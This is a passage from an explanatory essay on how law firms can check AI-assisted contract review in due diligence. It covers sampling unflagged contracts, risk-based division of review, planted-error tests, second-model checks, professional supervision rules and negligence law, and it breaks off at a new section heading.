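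The rule of three is also useful for judging a developer's test. In the test of LEXI by Hübers and colleagues, all 41 answers were right. Three divided by 41 is about 7%, so the true error rate could plausibly be that high. If the tool answered one question about each of 1,000 contracts, that could mean 70 wrong answers. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, a developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The rule accounts only for chance in sampling, so the error rate could be higher if the test documents were easier than the firm's own.

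*AtomCite* (2026), a study of AI checks on page citations, handled a similar result well. A spot-check of 50 of its 1,553 error labels found no mistakes, but the study still calculated how its results would change if 113 of the labels (7.3%) were wrong. A law firm could likewise ask whether its advice would change if seven more customers had a right to terminate.

A firm can use a sample to judge whether the AI's work is good enough, but most of the missed clauses will still be in contracts that nobody has read. With a sample of 300 contracts, the lawyers can expect to find one or two of the five. They need another method for contracts where a single miss would be serious.

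### Dividing review by risk

Williams takes from risk analysis the idea that a failure has three measurable dimensions: how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. A firm can multiply them to get the residual risk, the expected loss that remains after review:

residual risk = chance of an error × chance that it escapes review × loss if it does

The chance that the AI missed a clause in an unflagged contract is 5 in 944, and if nobody opens the contract, nobody will catch the miss. If the contract is with a customer whose loss would cost the buyer £2 million, the residual risk is about £10,600. For a photocopier lease with a possible loss of £2,000, it is about £11. A lawyer who charges £300 an hour and needs half an hour to read a contract costs £150, so reading it is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about £28,000. In the bank loans from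 the section on brief review, nearly half of the AI's blanks were wrong, so the threshold there is a little over £300.

The fees and losses are invented, and a firm would have to use its own. The formula also tends to understate the risk if the firm uses averages. An oddly worded termination right is easier for the AI to miss than a standard one and harder for a reviewer to notice, and it may well have been negotiated by a customer important enough to insist on it. All three factors are then above average in the same contract. A buyer that couldn't survive the loss of its largest customer should also pay more for protection than the expected loss alone would justify.

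Still, the formula gives a sensible division of labour. For our 1,000 contracts it might look like this:

- Lawyers read the 100 most important contracts in full, whatever the AI reported. These would include the bank loans, the largest customer and supplier contracts, the executives' employment agreements and anything the buyer's plans depend on, along with all amendments and side letters.
- Lawyers check the source behind every flag in the other 900 contracts, and read the relevant definitions and exceptions as well as the highlighted words.
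- Lawyers read a random 200 of those 900 contracts in full, looking for every type of clause on the list.

This takes the same 300 full readings as the sample in the table above, but they now definitely include the largest customer's contract. Suppose two of the five missed clauses are in the key contracts. The lawyers will come across both, and the random sample has a 53% chance of including at least one of the other three. However, this approach gives a weaker estimate of how the AI did on the less important contracts.

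Deal teams already had tools for this kind of sorting before generative AI. Mondaq describes how older software organised documents so that reviewers could spend their time on the most important ones. But the firm shouldn't rely on the AI alone to choose the key contracts. If the AI files a bank loan as general correspondence, the loan will be left off the list and miss the check that would have exposed the mistake. Lawyers can build the list without the AI by using revenue figures, bank statements and the buyer's own knowledge.

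The plan should also set out what to do when a full reading turns up a missed clause. The lawyer who finds it should work out why the AI missed it. If the page was badly scanned, the team can look for other bad scans. If the clause used the words "a transfer of a controlling interest" instead of "a change of control", the team can search for that wording, revise the question and run it again on all the contracts. If the miss was in a distribution agreement and nobody can explain it, the team may have to read every distribution agreement. The team then draws a new random sample from the contracts still unread. Peck likewise said in *Da Silva Moore* that he might order another round "or two or five or 500".

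The team should agree on these steps before anyone starts reading, because two days before signing it is very tempting to treat a missed clause as a one-off.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

A firm can estimate how often the AI makes mistakes by sampling its work, and it can estimate the possible loss from the target's accounts. But it usually has no idea how often its reviewers miss errors. One way to find out is to plant errors, which is how several of the experiments in the previous sections worked.

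Suppose a partner plants errors in 20 correct rows of the AI's table before the reviewers see it, by altering amounts, removing exceptions, or attaching quotations from the wrong contract. If the reviewers catch 15 of the 20, their catch rate is about 75%. If they also removed nine real errors, the table probably had about 12 to begin with and still has about three. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so the result is a rough guide.

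The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Reviewers will catch a liability cap of $5 trillion, which says little about whether they would notice a missing exception. The partner also needs a list of every change and has to reverse them all before the report goes out. (A made-up termination right that reached the client would be an embarrassing way to discover that the reviewers had missed it.)

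Planting can also test the AI's recall. The firm could add contracts with known clauses to the batch, perhaps altered copies of public agreements, and count how many of those clauses the AI finds. This takes less work than reading hundreds of contracts in the hope of finding a rare clause, but it measures recall only for the kinds of clauses the firm thought to plant.

### Asking a second AI

Reading 200 contracts takes a lawyer 100 hours, while a second AI can go through all 944 unflagged contracts in an afternoon. If the second AI also had a recall of 90%, and its mistakes were independent of the first AI's, it would find four or five of the five missed clauses.

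AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judge other systems' answers. Even an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges meant that the ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

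Using a different type of AI may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when instructed to watch for negation and the scope of a sentence. In contracts, misreading "except" or "not" can reverse the meaning of a clause.

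A second pass can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's top model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a single-author preprint and didn't test contracts.

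Changing the task may help more than changing the model. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave a model tax problems that contained contradictory facts. When asked to solve them, the model calculated a confident answer despite the contradiction, but it reported the conflict when asked to check the same input. A contract team could apply this by asking the second AI for every sentence that mentions ownership, shareholders or control, rather than asking again whether the contract has a change-of-control clause. A lawyer could then decide which sentences matter.

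The instructions also affect how much checking the AI does. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewed drafts containing twelve figures from a company's financial statements and could look up each figure. The instructions gave the error rate and the costs of checking. In almost every review, the AI looked up either all the figures or none, and it switched near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. It was good at correcting what it looked up, and in one part of the experiment it fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked that figure up. So a firm should be wary of telling the second AI that the first is highly accurate, and should record which contracts the second AI opened.

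The closest test of AI checking in law used court filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022, and added some real AI mistakes about what cases had decided. They gave several models search tools and up to 30 steps to find the errors.

| System | Errors it found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
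|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 did much better when it opened the sources, but about six in ten of its alarms were still false, even though half of the brief excerpts had a planted error. In real work with fewer errors, a larger share of its alarms would probably be false. Claude Code raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5's pattern is more useful to a due diligence team, because false alarms are easier to deal with than missed errors.

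The models found most invented cases and mismatched case names. They did worst on wrong page references, of which GPT-5 found only 52.8%, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases. Missing sources also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that the free database didn't return, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fabricated, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. An AI checking a data room could make the same mistake with an amendment that the seller hasn't uploaded. Liu and colleagues attributed more than a third of the errors GPT-5 missed in the categories they examined to its running out of steps before it had checked the citation. But the system also found more than ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

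Suppose the second AI finds two of the five missed clauses in our data room and also raises 11 false flags. Checking all 13 passages takes a lawyer about an hour and increases recall from 90% to 94%. That is very good value, and a firm that can afford one AI can almost certainly afford a second.

Two AIs can agree on most clauses and still miss some of the same ones. Suppose there are 50 clauses to find, and each AI finds 45, of which 43 are the same. Together they have found 47. An estimate that assumes their errors are independent would put the total at 45 × 45 ÷ 43, or about 47, suggesting that none are left. Both AIs missed the other three, perhaps because of odd wording, and a third model might miss them too. The lawyers should therefore draw their random sample after the second pass, from the contracts that neither AI flagged.

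### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the greater the need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in a post with the same title, defines the net value of AI as the efficiency gained minus the cost of verification. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to document review as well as to research and drafting. He says lawyers must "exhaustively verify" whatever the model produces.

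Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that lawyers have always checked the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also criticizes Yuvaraj for offering no time measurements and giving transactional and in-house lawyers only one paragraph in a 28-page paper. A reader disagreed in the comments, saying that an invented court case can take a long time to disprove because the lawyer has to search for something that doesn't exist. That is a fair point about legal research, but it matters less in a data room, where the lawyer can open the cited contract and see that the clause isn't there. The same reader added that finding what the AI left out is just as much a part of verification, and this applies fully to due diligence.

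We can test the paradox on our example with a time budget. Reading 1,000 contracts at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. Suppose the firm asks the AI ten questions, each producing 56 flags, and divides the work as described above.

| Task | Number | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the questions | | | 20 |
| Checking the source of every flag | 560 | 5 minutes | 47 |
| Reading the key contracts in full | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
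| Reading a random sample of the rest | 200 | 30 minutes | 100 |
| Total | | | 217 |

The firm saves 283 hours, or more than half. If the sample turns up a miss and the lawyers have to read another 150 contracts, the total rises to 292 hours and the firm still saves about 40%. But if "exhaustively verify" means that a lawyer must read every contract, the work takes 520 hours with the AI and 500 without it. In that case Yuvaraj is right, and the firm gets a second review of each contract but saves no time.

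The result depends on the assumptions, which are guesses. If the contracts are short and take ten minutes each to read, review with the AI takes 117 hours instead of 167, and the saving shrinks to 30%. The number of questions matters even more. If the firm asked about all 41 of CUAD's clause types and found them as often as they occur in CUAD, 1,000 contracts would produce about 12,300 flags. Checking each for five minutes would take over 1,000 hours, twice as long as reading the contracts at the pace first assumed. Lawyers could work faster by checking all the flags in a contract together, but they would then be reading most of it anyway. A firm that wants to save time should ask the AI only questions whose answers could affect the deal.

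The 500-hour figure is also a problem because, as the first section described, lawyers rarely read every contract even before AI. If the firm would have read 150 contracts, the old method took 75 hours, and the new one takes almost three times as long. Measured in hours alone, Yuvaraj's paradox looks stronger than he makes it. For the extra 142 hours, the buyer gets some knowledge of the other 850 contracts, which nobody would otherwise have opened. If those contracts include side letters and mid-sized customers, that knowledge may be worth paying for. If they are mostly photocopier leases, the firm could run the AI on them, check the few flags that matter, and tell the client that no lawyer read the rest.

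## What professional rules require of the supervising lawyer

The time budget above saves more than half the hours only because 700 of the 1,000 contracts are not read in full by any lawyer. A firm that works this way has to be able to defend it to its regulator, which can discipline lawyers for checking too little even if the client loses nothing. Whether they also owe the client damages is for the courts to decide. Under both American and English rules, the lawyer is responsible for whatever the AI produces. Neither set of rules specifies how many documents the lawyer has to open, so the firm has to work that out from the tool, the task and the harm a mistake could do.

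### When American lawyers may check less

American states write their own conduct rules, mostly based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). Lawyers must be competent and must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work of people they supervise meets the same professional standards. *From Process to Evidence* explains that competence in New York includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of the technology a lawyer uses.

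The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes, but it is the usual starting point. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand reasonably well what a tool can and can't do, and match the amount of verification to the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

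The Mississippi Bar repeated that passage word for word in its Opinion No. 267, and an article in the National Law Review calls the passage wrong. The criticism seems fair for tools designed for lawyers, because a product's intended market is weak evidence of its error rate. Opinion 512 itself cites the study by Magesh and colleagues, in which research tools built for lawyers still hallucinated.

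Experience with a tool is a better reason to check less, but only for errors the lawyer would have noticed. Suppose a lawyer has used a contract tool on 20 deals, checked every flag against its source, and can't remember a missed clause. She knows a good deal about the tool's false flags but almost nothing about the clauses it misses, because nobody read the unflagged contracts, and she would hear of a missed clause only if a customer later used it and the client told her.

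A random sample of the unflagged contracts fills that gap. A firm that reviews 300 of them and finds no missed clause can reasonably leave the remaining low-value contracts, such as photocopier leases, unread. That result would not justify skipping the largest customer's contract.

The result also holds only for the task the firm tested. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents, then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones, and may not see how different the two tasks are. A deal team could make the same mistake by testing a tool on change-of-control clauses in English supply agreements and then trusting it with exclusivity clauses in German ones.

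### How English rules lead to a sample

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. Its code of conduct makes solicitors accountable for work that others do under them, and requires them to supervise it effectively. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, guidance that takes account of a Court of Appeal ruling from March 2026, explains how to choose the amount of checking. There is "no single model of supervision". A firm should consider, among other things, how badly defective work would harm clients, how much judgement the work takes, and how experienced the person doing it is.

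The SRA comes close to specifying a level of review based on these factors. If the work is high-risk, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. If it is broadly low-risk and standardised, a small sample might be reasonable, but it should include work that the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at.

This last condition fits AI contract review well. In our example, the 56 flags are in effect the work that the tool has put in front of the lawyer, and the 944 unflagged contracts are the rest, so a source check alone doesn't meet the condition. The SRA wrote the condition for human staff, who tend to ask for help with the problems they have noticed, but the same reasoning applies to the tool.

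In one of the guidance's fictional case studies, junior staff at Firm K do a large volume of high-risk work, and their supervisors check only a small sample because they can't realistically see every file. The SRA would not consider this effective supervision, and it tells the firm to pay for more supervisors if its business model depends on such work. A firm with 1,000 important contracts and two weeks to read them would therefore be unlikely to persuade the SRA that the volume justified checking only a small sample.

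In the other case study, six paralegals use a detailed template to advise clients on new leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they should also read the leases. The supervising partner looks only at the difficult questions they bring her, so the mistake continues for more than five years and leads to a £15,000 fine. An AI working from an outdated list of questions would fail similarly, answering every question correctly but not reporting a new kind of clause. A lawyer would find that clause only by reading some contracts in full.

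For advisory or transactional work, the SRA's guidance accepts that the final product might be the only key stage at which the supervisor needs to see the work. A partner might mistake this for permission to read only the finished due diligence report. But the SRA expects supervisors to look more closely at more complex work, and the report won't show which clauses the AI missed.

A short section on AI later in the guidance asks firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice, and to give the output "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility. In *AI and due diligence*, a guest post on the website Legal Futures, the legal researcher Eleonora Dimitrova complains that no regulator has said whether lawyers must check AI output line by line or whether sampling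 is enough. The section on AI doesn't settle this. The general part of the guidance comes closer to an answer, if a firm is willing to treat the AI as one more source of work to supervise.

The SRA followed up on 17 August 2026 with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on client confidentiality and false information in "court, or other, documents". Such false information includes a termination right that a due diligence report quotes from the wrong contract. The notice does not discuss reports that omit a real termination right, although the general duties of competence and supervision still apply to them.

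Under the notice's section on confidentiality, client information may go into an AI system only if contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. A firm that runs the unflagged contracts through a second AI from another developer, as the previous section suggested, therefore has to examine that developer's terms first. Solicitors who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action.

### Why the rule on court citations doesn't carry over

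Courts have been much stricter about documents filed with them. In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two judges dealt with lawyers who had cited cases that didn't exist. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges decided against contempt proceedings, but told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future cases, the court will ask whether they did. According to the SRA's notice, the solicitor and barrister in *Ayinde* faced an application for wasted costs, and the court referred them to their regulators. The SRA concludes from the judgment that lawyers must verify everything in their submissions.

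New York's courts have a similar rule. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161, in force since 1 June. It permits the use of AI in preparing court papers and advises against requiring people to disclose its use. Each court may also adopt a model rule under which anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they have done so. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* notes that Part 161 largely reflects duties lawyers already had.

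Part 161 doesn't apply to due diligence, because a report to a buyer isn't a paper submitted to a court. A firm might still want to adopt "verify everything" as its own rule, but the amount of work depends on whether the rule applies to what the AI reported or to what it left out.

If a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to check, a lawyer needs two and a half hours to know whether every case exists. The equivalent check in our data room is to open the passage behind each of the 56 flags, which takes just under five hours and shows just as conclusively whether the quoted words are there. To check the 944 blanks, she would have to read 944 contracts, which would take 472 hours, and she might still miss a clause.

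The rule for court papers is easier to satisfy partly because it covers omissions less fully. A brief can also leave out a decisive case, but the SRA's code requires solicitors to draw the court's attention only to relevant cases "of which you are aware", which is a much more modest duty than finding every relevant case. Part 161's model rule covers only fabricated or fictitious content. Neither rule requires lawyers to prove that nothing is missing, even in documents filed in court, where they owe their strictest duties.

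The two kinds of work also differ in whether the client can agree to less checking. A buyer can tell its lawyers to ignore small contracts because the buyer bears the risk, but no client can authorise a lawyer to check only half the citations in a brief, because the judge and the other side rely on them too. Williams makes the related point that one fabricated case in a brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the documents in a review.

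Part of the strict rule does apply to due diligence. A false statement in a due diligence report takes about as little effort to catch as a false citation, and the SRA's warning is not limited to court documents. A firm that tells a client about a termination right without opening the contract will struggle to justify skipping a five-minute check. Checking every finding in the report against its source is therefore a sensible minimum, whatever the firm decides about the unflagged contracts.

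### How far an AI resembles a junior lawyer

Dimitrova writes that giving document review to an AI is no different in legal principle from giving it to a trainee, because the solicitor remains responsible for the result. She is right about responsibility. According to the SRA's notice, AI has no separate legal personality, so a regulator has nobody else to hold to account. The comparison also gives firms familiar habits to follow, such as clear instructions, early checks and a second look at anything unusual.

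The comparison with a trainee is less helpful for deciding how much to check. A partner who sees a trainee summarise three difficult loan agreements well can reasonably assume that the trainee will manage an ordinary lease. An AI's skills are more uneven. A partner who spot-checked GPT-4.1 mini on identifying the parties and the governing law would badly misjudge how it handles uncapped liability, on which it did poorly in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

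Supervision also relies on the junior to speak up. The SRA advises people under supervision to flag issues in good time and say when they need help. It lets firms run standard processes if staff pass non-standard issues to the supervisor. A trainee who can't make sense of a definition will usually ask someone, but an AI may return "not found" in the same format as its other 943 blanks. The evidence on confidence scores gives little reason to think that the AI will reliably mark the doubtful ones. The supervisor therefore has to look for problems that a trainee might have raised.

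AI's speed makes supervision harder. At 30 minutes a contract, a junior lawyer needs about three months to read 1,000 contracts. If the lawyer misunderstands what counts as a change of control, a partner who checks the work in the first week can correct the mistake while most of the contracts are still unread. An AI makes the same mistake on all 1,000 contracts in an afternoon, although the firm can also fix it much faster by correcting the question and running it again on everything. For human staff, the SRA tells firms to consider how many people one supervisor can effectively oversee. If we apply that advice to AI, the number of findings matters more than the number of tools, and a partner with one tool and 12,300 flags has too much to supervise.

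The SRA expects a supervisor to check a larger share of a trainee's work than of work by someone with a long record of doing similar work to a good standard. An AI product's track record may no longer show how well it works after an update, because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the product's name and screen the same. Williams adds that performance is often unstable even within a named version. A firm that has reduced its checks because of two good years should return to closer checking after an update, at least until it has repeated its tests.

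The comparison with junior lawyers also leaves out one advantage of AI, which is that it is easier to test. A firm can run a tool on 300 contracts with known answers before using it on a client's documents, and can repeat the test whenever it likes, which trainees would not tolerate. A firm that supervises AI exactly as it supervises juniors, by looking over some of the work and forming an impression, gives up the best method it has for finding out how good the tool is.

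### The complaint that rules ask for evidence nobody has

Williams studied the rules, guidelines and reports on AI that apply in New York's courts, and found that they repeatedly call for evidence of reliability that doesn't exist. Course instructors tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. Legal aid organisations are supposed to track their own error rates. In 2026, a committee of the New York State Bar Association questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, and told them to vet tools for reliability and accuracy even though it acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks weren't available.

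In his view, legal institutions respond to this gap with procedures such as policies, training and mandatory review. These are easy to audit and give an "illusion of diligence", but a rule to "verify the output" doesn't specify how much verification a particular tool needs. His main example is *Withers*, the Mississippi case from the section on brief review.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026) describes a dispute about legal fees in which lawyers on both sides filed papers citing cases that didn't exist. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, had used research software that her firm had acquired about three months earlier. The software covered the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. Most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had dealt with AI,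 and the firm's policy required its lawyers to verify the output independently, but she checked none of it. The lawyer on the other side, a sole practitioner with no AI policy, hadn't checked her citations either.

The court barred both from appearing before it for two years, and fined the partner $3,500 and the sole practitioner $2,500. It did not attribute the difference in fines to the policy alone, but it called the partner's disregard of the policy "particularly egregious" and treated it as a sign of bad faith. So a policy that nobody follows can leave a lawyer worse off than having none. The partner also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented, but the court gave her no credit for what it called, quoting an earlier decision, a "stroke of pure luck". Each side's local lawyer had let a colleague file papers in their name without checking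 them, and each had to pay $1,000 and leave the case. Their sanctions are relevant to any partner who signs off a due diligence report on a colleague's word.

*Withers* supports only part of Williams's complaint. It shows that a policy and training don't guarantee that anyone checks. But the partner did no verification, so her problem wasn't uncertainty about how much her tool needed. Better data on error rates would probably have made no difference, whereas spending a few minutes on each citation would have. The lack of evidence matters more in a case like our 944 blanks, where a conscientious lawyer has no obvious way to tell when to stop checking.

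Deal teams are better placed than the litigators Williams has in mind, though, because they can produce some of the missing evidence themselves. They can review a sample of the contracts a tool did not flag to measure how it did on one task with the client's own documents, which is the kind of evidence he says the duties require. But other firms never see the results, so each firm has to do its own testing to learn what its competitors may already know.

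Regulators have a reasonable case for not setting a number. The SRA describes its approach as focused on outcomes, which means it sets the standard and leaves firms free to meet it with new tools and methods. The New York City Bar Association deliberately kept its 2024 opinion on AI general because the tools change quickly. A fixed number would also give very uneven protection. Suppose a regulator told firms to read 10% of their unflagged contracts. In our data room, that sample would be 94 contracts, with a 41% chance of including at least one of the five missed clauses. In a data room ten times as large with the same error rates, the chance would be over 99%. In a data room with 94 unflagged contracts and one missed clause, it would be about 10%.

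The drawback is that a firm without evidence can call almost any amount of review proportionate. Dimitrova says some firms insist on two human reviewers while others rely entirely on the vendor's testing. She gives no figures, but the rules would allow that much variation. A regulator could reduce it without fixing a sample size by requiring firms to test for omissions and record the result. Williams's findings come from one American state, and he notes that civil-law countries are also active in this area, so lawyers elsewhere may face duties with a different emphasis.

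### What the lawyer should write down

Under a flexible standard, lawyers must be able to show why they chose the level of checking they did. The SRA's code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and the SRA expects firms to have evidence of their supervision arrangements and the risk-based reasons for them. Emails, file notes and time records are enough, and lawyers don't have to document every conversation about a draft. For a review with AI, the file should probably contain at least the following:

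| What to record | What it helps the lawyer show |
|---|---|
| The scope agreed with the client, including any materiality threshold | Why some contracts got less attention or none |
| The tool, its version, its settings, the exact questions and the date of each run | Which answers a test result applies to |
| The files received, and those the software could not read | That missing or illegible documents were followed up |
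| The list of key contracts and the reasons for choosing them | Why lawyers read these in full |
| The size of each sample, how the team drew it, and the range of results consistent with it | That the team looked for omissions, and how many could remain |
| Who checked which findings, and what they corrected | That the source check took place |
| Each missed clause, its likely cause and the team's response | That the team acted on what it found |

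For our data room, the main points of the note would fit on a page. The team might record that lawyers read 100 key contracts in full, checked the source of all 560 flags and read a random 200 of the other contracts. They might add that the sample turned up one missed clause with unusual wording, and describe how they looked for others like it. They should also identify the contracts that no lawyer read, so that they can do the same in the report to the client.

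The team should write down its reasons before the work starts. A note explaining why the distribution agreements were low-risk is far more convincing if it was written before anyone found a problem in one of them. Insurers may also read the note, because many liability insurers now ask law firms which AI systems they use and how they verify the output, according to Dimitrova.

None of this proves that the checking was done well. LEXI lets a lawyer mark an item as complete, but the mark looks the same whether the lawyer read the clause or just clicked. A firm can strengthen the record by adding the results of planted-error tests and by having the software log when each reviewer opened each source passage. Such a log can also count against the firm, as the policy did in *Withers*. For example, it might show that one associate approved 560 findings in 40 minutes, or about four seconds per finding.

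## How a court would judge the review after a missed clause

That log would harm the firm most in a negligence claim. Suppose the buyer completes the purchase, and three months later a customer terminates its contract under a change-of-control clause that the AI missed and no lawyer read. To recover its loss from the lawyers under English law, the buyer has to prove that they had a duty to take care over that contract, that they did less than a competent solicitor would have done, that a competent review would have prevented the loss, and that the loss falls within the risk they were hired to guard against. American courts ask broadly the same questions, though they answer some of them differently.

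A serious mistake with AI can still leave a client with almost nothing to claim. In the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the law firm Pinsent Masons had to answer for misleading statements it made to the court in an insolvency matter. The Law Gazette reports that when the judge queried a point, the firm's reply cited a rule he had never heard of, which turned out to be an AI hallucination. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine*, the client suffered only a minimal delay and the firm agreed to pay the extra costs. In the Gazette, the tax disputes lawyer Cécile Perrault expects negligence claims to come from less dramatic mistakes, such as a summary that leaves out an important qualification, and our missed clause is a mistake of this kind.

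Few cases about harm caused by AI have reached the English courts, so lawyers rely heavily on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement written by barristers and published in July 2026. The Taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most of these disputes. Its statement isn't binding, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out, but courts may still give it weight. The Taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

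### What the lawyers agreed to do

A court would start with the engagement letter, the contract between the firm and its client. If the letter limits the review to contracts worth more than £100,000 a year, the lawyers normally have no duty to read one worth £20,000. Within the agreed scope, English law implies a promise to use reasonable care and skill, but not to find everything.

A firm can make a stricter promise by accident. DAC Beachcroft notes that a contract may specify which AI system to use or a result the system must achieve, such as an accuracy threshold. Suppose a firm promises that its review will find at least 95% of the change-of-control clauses. In our data room the AI found 45 of 50, or 90%, so if nobody finds the other five, the firm has broken its promise however careful it was. The firm may not know it has fallen short, because a sample of 300 contracts can't reliably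 distinguish 90% from 95%. A promise to read certain contracts and draw a sample of a certain size is much safer, because the firm can tell whether it has done so.

In *Credit Lyonnais v Russell Jones & Walker* (2002), the High Court held that a solicitor who becomes aware of a risk to the client while doing the agreed work must tell the client about it. This duty applies even when the scope is narrow, so an associate who comes across a termination right in a contract below the threshold should mention it.

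American lawyers can also limit the scope of their work. The ABA's model rules require the limit to be reasonable and the client to give informed consent, so in practice the lawyers must explain what they will leave out and why that might matter.

### What a competent lawyer would have done

English courts judge professional negligence by the test in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of the profession would have done the same, even if others would not. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that that body's opinion must withstand logical analysis.

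A firm accused of checking too little could call experienced deal lawyers to testify that they also read only the passages the AI has flagged. That might be enough under *Bolam* alone, but under *Bolitho* the buyer's barrister can ask how this practice was supposed to reveal a clause the AI hadn't flagged. The deal lawyers would need a good answer, for instance that the unflagged contracts were too small to matter or that the firm had tested the tool for omissions.

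Courts have found solicitors negligent even when they followed common practice. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a lender's solicitors in Hong Kong handed over the loan money in return for a promise from the other side's solicitor to send the documents later, and that solicitor disappeared with the money. Nearly every firm in Hong Kong did business this way. The Privy Council still found the lender's solicitors negligent, because the risk was obvious and they could easily have avoided it. A source check alone seems open to the same criticism if some of the unflagged contracts are important.

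Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects courts to hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done, and says the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Judges have often decided claims against solicitors without much expert help because they know the work themselves. They are less likely to know how often a contract tool misses a clause, so the testing evidence from the earlier sections could matter a good deal.

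Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists six ways in which, according to the Taskforce, lawyers may breach their duty when they use AI:

- They don't investigate the system before using it for clients.
- They don't understand it well enough.
- They don't tell the client that they are using it.
- They put confidential information into a system that isn't secure.
- They don't make sure that someone has tested it for the task.
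- They don't oversee its output, for example because they give the client an answer that nobody has reviewed.

Testing and oversight matter most for a missed clause. According to Legal Futures, the Taskforce says that oversight may require a professional to identify and address the risk of errors in the system. An omission is one of those errors, so a firm that knows its tool misses clauses has a weak defence if it checked only what the tool found. The Taskforce doesn't say how many unflagged contracts the firm should have read, so a court would have to decide that on the evidence.

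In *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, Flenley asks whether the law should judge work done by an AI by the standard of a competent human solicitor or by some other test. The choice of test may matter less than it seems in due diligence, because the lawyers chose the tool, wrote the questions and decided what to check. A court can ask whether a competent solicitor would have done those things in the same way, which makes it less important whether the AI read the contract "negligently".

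The firm may therefore win even though the AI was wrong. Clyde & Co describes the equivalent problem in medicine. A clinician who reasonably relied on a tool is not in breach if its output was wrong, and the patient has to consider suing the company that made or supplied the tool. A corporate buyer would find this difficult because it usually has no contract with the AI supplier, and English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant. Strict liability for defective products doesn't help either. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that it covers death, injury and damage to private property, and is probably relevant only to AI built into physical products.

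American courts ask whether the lawyer showed the competence and diligence that lawyers normally exercise in similar circumstances. The decision usually requires expert testimony, and a jury may make it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the residual-risk calculation in the section on sampling, where half an hour of a lawyer's time cost £150 and leaving the most valuable customer contract unread carried an expected loss of about £10,600. Courts rarely do this arithmetic in cases against professionals, but a barrister or an American trial lawyer could use those two numbers to support an argument.

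### Whether lawyers can be negligent for not using AI

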